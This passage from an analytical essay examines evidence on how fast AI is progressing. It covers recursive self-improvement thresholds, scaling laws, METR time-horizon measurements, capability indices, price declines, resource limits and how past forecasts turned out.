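where f is the share of tasks left to people and ρ is a negative number that is larger in size when tasks are poorer substitutes for each other. With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1, output rises a hundredfold. That is enormous, but it happens only once. Spread over ten years it means growth of 58% a year, and over fifty years about 10%. The calculation also assumes that people can move freely to the tasks that remain, as if an accountant could retrain as a surgeon. And Erdil and Besiroglu admit that they have no good way to estimate f.

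In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) considers seven historical upheavals, including writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons. He finds that none was a strict singularity, because societies eventually absorbed each of them into new institutions. This is a reasonable argument against predictions that all familiar rules will cease to apply. But institutions can survive a permanent change in the rate of growth, as they did in the Industrial Revolution, and output could grow ten times as fast as it does now without becoming infinite or ungovernable. None of the seven upheavals let people buy additional researchers, so they don't show what would happen if someone could. Makrehchi allows for this, since one of his tests for whether AI is breaking with the past is whether AI systems improve their own training without human oversight.

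Governments might also prevent such growth, though Erdil and Besiroglu think they are unlikely to do so for long, partly because of a British precedent. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out both. This shows how hard it is to stop a profitable technology from spreading abroad. It is weaker evidence about whether a country can restrain a technology at home, which Britain was not trying to do.

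### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

A smaller feedback loop can start before the whole economy is automated. AI systems already help to write the software that trains their successors. It is unclear whether this help is enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration:

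(return to research) × (research gained per point of capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining many tests of AI systems into one score. Better algorithms reach the same score with less computation. Efficiency in this sense has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, which makes the return to research about 1. Every time efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7, the index rises by about 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

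Cunningham and colleagues have only a rough estimate of the actual figure. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, the best Claude models gained 16 points. Anthropic's staff reported that an AI model made them about four times as productive. If that whole productivity gain came in the same period, each point raised productivity by 4^(1/16) − 1, or 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes people's own tasks, which are only part of research. By this estimate, the loop is well short of the threshold.

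The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. One of the estimates they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the loop has already passed. Another estimate, of 2.5-fold a year, raises the threshold to 18%. The 9% is also an average over a period in which the benefit was growing. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came with the last four points, each of those points was worth 19%. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

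A loop below the threshold can still more than double the rate of progress that comes from adding people and chips. In this model, each improvement in algorithms leads to further improvements worth a fraction of the first. With 9% per point, the fraction is about 0.56, and the series 1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … adds up to 2.3. Progress would still slow down if the numbers of people and chips stopped growing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a similar model. AI can progress rapidly without amplifying itself, and it can start to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration.

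Fast progress in AI is poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop, because growth in computing power alone would produce rapid gains. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

AI companies are using AI more in their research. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, and he guesses that staff had gained access to a new model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from chatbots that wrote snippets of code to agents that write whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in mid-2026 as in 2024, and that an April model made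 better research decisions than people 64% of the time. But spending measures what goes into research, and lines of code are an intermediate product, as the studies of software releases showed. All these figures also come from companies that sell the systems.

METR ran a more direct test using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work. It then gave six AI models the contest's already highly optimised code and up to $10,000 each. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

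*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but reaches only the low branches. The robot may pick many apples on its first day and very few after that. A burst of improvements after the release of a new model could therefore end quickly, and we could mistake it for the start of an explosion.

Even a lasting acceleration might be limited to AI research. AI might become excellent at tasks with a clear score, such as making code run faster, without becoming much better at jobs where success is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

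### What the loop would need

None of these curves gives a date for a growth explosion. Von Foerster's formula describes a feedback loop that stopped working in the 1960s. If AI started a new loop, its speed would depend on how much AI workers cost and how hard new ideas were to find at that time, and we can't estimate either from historical population data.

The causal argument is still sound if its conditions hold. AI would have to do nearly all the work of production and research, including physical work, because any work left to people would limit growth. So far, there is little sign in the economy of AI doing this. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

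Firms must also be able to turn output into more AI labour without chips, electricity or land becoming much more expensive. At present, investors who expect future profits provide much of the money for computing power, so the loop from output to computing power is only partly closed. Local opposition can also limit physical expansion, and it helped to stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

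For growth to accelerate, AI must add to research at least as fast as new ideas get harder to find. Evidence on this condition could improve sooner than evidence on the others. AI companies know how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI agents, and Cunningham and colleagues have asked them to publish these figures. An experiment that gave some teams a newer model while keeping their computing power fixed would be even more informative.

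Finally, people would have to keep reinvesting the proceeds, and governments would have to let them. The population loop ended while technology was still improving, because families who could afford more children chose to have fewer. Owners of AI systems could likewise decide to spend their income instead of buying more machines, or voters could decide growth was fast enough.

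## AI's own trend lines

Population, reactors and telephone cables bear on AI only by analogy. Researchers have recently found regularities in AI itself, and a forecaster who extends one of these does not have to choose a reference class of older technologies. The records are much shorter than those for solar modules or coal, but AI researchers can run experiments on some of the regularities.

### What scaling laws predict

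Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge amount of text. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−2), or about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a power law as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of text or the computation used in training. Wright's law has the same form, with cumulative production as the input. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this version:

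L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens of text. The loss stays above 1.69 however large N and D become, because no model can predict text perfectly.

DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests.

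People call these regularities laws because, like some laws of physics, they plot as straight lines on logarithmic charts over many orders of magnitude. They have also passed a demanding test in which, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Unlike historians of Moore's law, researchers can also choose N and D and measure the loss that results, which is the kind of intervention Woodward had in mind.

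AI scaling laws are still empirical rules, because no accepted theory predicts their exponents. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra computation to train larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, and the industry changed its practice.

The larger gap is between a model's loss and its usefulness. From Gopher to Chinchilla, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from 13.6% to 14.4%, while the score on a large set of exam questions rose from 60% to 67.5%. Nobody could have worked out the second change from the first. The formula also covers only the first stage of training. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) attributes much of that year's progress to later training in reasoning, and says the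 progress came largely without bigger training runs.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in 2025, is closer to a measure of usefulness. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, not how long the model works.

No ordinary test could cover the whole period from 2019 to 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that questions easy enough for GPT-2 in 2019 would be trivial for a 2025 model. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps that take a programmer about a second to projects that take many hours, and measured them all by how long they take humans.

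Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. The current version has 228 tasks, mostly in software, each with a program that scores the result. About four professionals typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid measured time and uses an expert's figure. Each AI model then attempts the tasks repeatedly without help, and METR fits a curve:

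ln[p/(1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). This is Fisher and Pry's straight line, with task length in place of the date.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and its odds of success double each time the task length halves. At two hours the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%, and at one hour they are 4 to 1, or 80%. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. People who hear that a model "can do four-hour tasks" may not realise that it fails half of them.

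The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objected early on to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. The measure works fairly well for METR's software tasks, where human time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). But Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the length of task AI can complete from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. They also cite work on video tasks and on a broad range of economic tasks in which human time predicted success poorly.

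### Three doubling times and two tests

In its January update, METR (2026) gives different growth rates for different starting dates. Each rate produces a different forecast when projected from the same value, the 320 minutes METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

| Period of the data | Doubling time | Implied horizon four months later | Implied date for a working month (167 hours) |
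|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 8 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 10 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 14 hours | February 2027 |

About four months later, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the model's horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% range of 8.5 to 55 hours. All three forecasts were too low, and the one based on the fastest rate was the closest.

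This is a weak test, because the range for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes. Even if the horizon were known to double every 89 days, that range would give forecasts from 7 to 32 hours. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the start and the outcome are not strictly comparable. Starting from the later value of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5, the three forecasts become about 7.5, 9 and 13 hours. The growth rates hardly changed. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's later results, gives doubling times of 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

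An older forecast provides a cleaner test. In March 2025, METR reported a doubling time of about seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before, had a horizon of 56 minutes, so the rule implied about 137 minutes by November. On the same set of tasks, Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes. The horizon grew, as the rule implied, but the forecast was less than half the measured value. The measurement was very uncertain, though, and its range (110 to 1,268 minutes) includes the forecast.

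Part of the apparent speed-up comes from a change in the tasks used to measure it. When METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, its estimates of the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Both changes make the trend line steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 even though no new models were added.

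The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the times recorded for humans to complete the tasks and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the recorded times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every recorded time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. If METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured growth. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

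### Why the measure reached its ceiling

METR estimates how long a task must take people before a model succeeds only half the time, so it needs tasks that the model usually fails. By early 2026, few such tasks were left. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those.

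With so few hard tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Gregory Lewis (2026) reports in *General capability* that editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter. The better results make the fitted curve steeper, so it falls to 50% success at a shorter task length.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the collection as "now nearly saturated", and METR has since called values above 16 hours unreliable. In June it also warned that its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. Any sudden acceleration or slowdown that appears in the latest points on the chart is therefore mostly noise.

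In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with results from a new collection of longer, more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

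One likely reason is that developers now train models with reinforcement learning. It rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best where a computer can check success, as in mathematics and coding. This training helps most on the kind of tasks that METR could score automatically.

### Smooth on one scale, abrupt on another

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines about 50 tests, so it can keep rising after models reach the maximum score on any one of them. The best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch's page *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, after which the index rose about 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before. It has continued to rise at roughly that rate.

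Lewis argues that the index's steady rise of 15 points a year and a time horizon that doubles every few months are the same trend on different axes, though the first sounds far less dramatic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 15 points a year is three doublings, or one every four months, which is close to METR's rate since 2023.

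Neither axis measures capability in equal steps. Lewis points out that if we took hours literally, the advance from Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. The index converts test scores into points with a formula that assumes scores on every test rise with ability along the same S-shaped curve, and a different assumption would space the models differently. We can trust the order in which the index ranks models much more than the distances between them.

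For the same reason, the 2024 speed-up in one measure may not confirm the speed-up in the other. Reasoning models appeared that year, but researchers also introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, which separate such models more sharply than older tests did. METR's harder tasks probably have the same effect. Lewis concedes that this explanation is far from proved.

Scores followed a very different pattern in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of the puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.5% around the test's release in March (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It then reported scores of 30% in July (*Claude Opus 5*) and 63% in early September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

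An abrupt rise like this can come from gradual improvement. Suppose a puzzle takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, of such puzzles, while one that is right 99% of the time solves 61%. Someone who recorded only solved puzzles would see this gain of nine percentage points in accuracy per step as a jump from useless to fairly good.

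Whether AI progress on ARC-AGI-3 jumped in 2026 also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the score rose by about 7 a month until July and 24 a month afterwards. If we convert the scores to ln[p/(1 − p)], as Epoch's formula in effect does, they rose by about 1.1 a month and then 1.0. Three scores can't establish a trend, and the software around the model also affects the results, since Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with tools designed by OpenAI. A company deciding whether to use a system cares about the share of jobs it completes, so percentage points may be the right scale for that purpose.

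The newest dispute about an index concerns Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The result depends on unreleased models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the chart in several ways and favours a single jump with the Mythos model, followed by growth about 1.6 times as fast as before. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports.

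### From test tasks to real work

METR's original paper listed ways its tasks differ from ordinary work, and Nathan Witkin builds his criticism on them in *Against the METR graph*. A program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. He also considers the sample of people timed on the tasks too small and unrepresentative.

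Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. Naam calculates that the longest real tasks AI can complete 80% of the time would take a person about 9 minutes at Google. At OpenAI, this 80% horizon is about 16 minutes after he adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the index and METR's chart are about nine hours, 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates imply.

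OpenAI reads its results more favourably. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. We can reconcile the two readings by fitting METR's kind of line to the published success rates, taking about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each task-length group.

| Month, 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
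|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon barely changes. The agents got much better at long tasks but still failed many short ones. This calculation is rough because each line has only two points, and the values in the 80% column are extrapolated well beyond the data, though the last is close to Naam's own figure.

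Results from real work support the exponential trend at one level of reliability but undermine it at another. Which level matters depends on how serious a failure would be. A researcher can run an agent on ten experiments and discard the five that go wrong, but a payroll department can't accept that failure rate. Success rates also varied by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers give harder tasks to better agents, the figures understate the improvement.

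### How fast does the price of a fixed ability fall?

Estimates of AI price trends differ far more than those for solar modules. In *Welcome to LLMflation*, Guido Appenzeller (2024) estimated that the price of reaching a given test score falls 10-fold a year. In Epoch's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025) found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found rates of 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

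These differences compound quickly. A job that costs $1 today would cost 4 cents in two years if prices fell fivefold a year, and 0.04 cents if they fell fiftyfold a year.

Much of the disagreement about how fast AI prices fall comes from which level of ability is held fixed and when the series starts. The first model to reach a new score is usually the most expensive on the market, so a series that begins there starts with a steep drop. Annualizing over a short period exaggerates the drop further. If a rival appears after three months at a tenth of the price, the annual rate is a ten-thousandfold drop, though nobody expects three more such drops that year. A small model can also match an older one on a popular test and still be worse at other tasks.

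Many of these series use the price per token. Reasoning models write far more tokens for each answer, so the price of a finished job may fall more slowly than the price per token. Lower prices also don't necessarily mean lower bills. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September.

All the estimated rates are much faster than the fall in transistor costs, but the record is too short to determine the true rate.

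### What keeps the trends going

Popper's exercise of imagining what would end a trend is fairly easy for AI, because researchers have measured several of the inputs.

The computation used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4–5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024). Better chips account for part of this growth, and higher spending for much of the rest. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, if the largest run cost $100 million in 2023, the largest in 2033 would cost over $600 billion. The growth in spending has to slow well before then unless AI brings in enormous revenue.

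Electricity sets a similar limit. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. If the record capacity doubled every year, in nine years a single site would need about as much power as the whole United States uses now.

Text is running short as well. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) expected developers to use up the public stock of human writing between 2026 and 2032. Developers have partly avoided this limit by training models on problems with checkable answers, for which they can generate new material. This has kept test scores rising, but it changes what drives the trend and probably favours some abilities over others.

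Research effort is the hardest input to separate from the others. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, which it attributes mostly to help from AI. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the pace depends on budgets that investors could cut.

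The trends could also end because people decide to slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have supported him. Competition works against a slowdown. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to outdo each other's time horizons. They are helping to sustain a trend that they also watch, as the chip makers did with their roadmap, but the AI companies have no agreed timetable.

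No one knows when any of these limits will be reached, and a slowdown in one input may not affect the trend immediately. But a forecaster who extends the time-horizon trend to 2030 is also assuming that money, chips and power will keep growing at roughly recent rates for about four more years, or that methods will improve enough to make up for slower growth.

### How recent forecasts have turned out

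The best argument for extrapolating is that people who expected AI to progress more slowly have repeatedly been wrong. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI test results a year ahead. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that the forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% on competition mathematics problems, and the actual best was 50.3%. But they overestimated progress on one test, which measured how well image recognition withstands deliberate interference.

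In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast she made in January 2026 from METR's trend. She calculated that the long-run rate implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster rate was the true one. By early March METR had already measured about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. The forecast may never be checkable on the original tasks, because METR does not trust values above 16 hours.

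The research on Anthropic surprised people in the same direction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR's central estimate was close to 2.

Forecasts about AI at work have instead overestimated progress. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of the code its own engineers merged, and few companies use AI as heavily. Naam reports that the *AI 2027* scenario predicted AI would complete software tasks several months long by late 2026, and he calculates that it overestimated the length of real research tasks AI could complete by a factor of more than 100. Mowshowitz compares how much AI speeds up research,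 and by that measure he considers progress at Anthropic several months ahead of the same scenario.

Most of the forecasts that proved too slow were about tests with checkable answers, while those that proved too fast were about what AI would do inside organisations. These forecasts are too few to give a reliable error rate, and people remember the striking misses best, but they do give a reason to treat the two kinds separately. Expecting scores on checkable tasks to keep rising for another year assumes only that conditions will stay close to those in which past scores rose. To infer from those scores that AI will soon run a research department, one must also assume that reliability and judgement will improve at the same rate as the scores, which did not happen in 2026.
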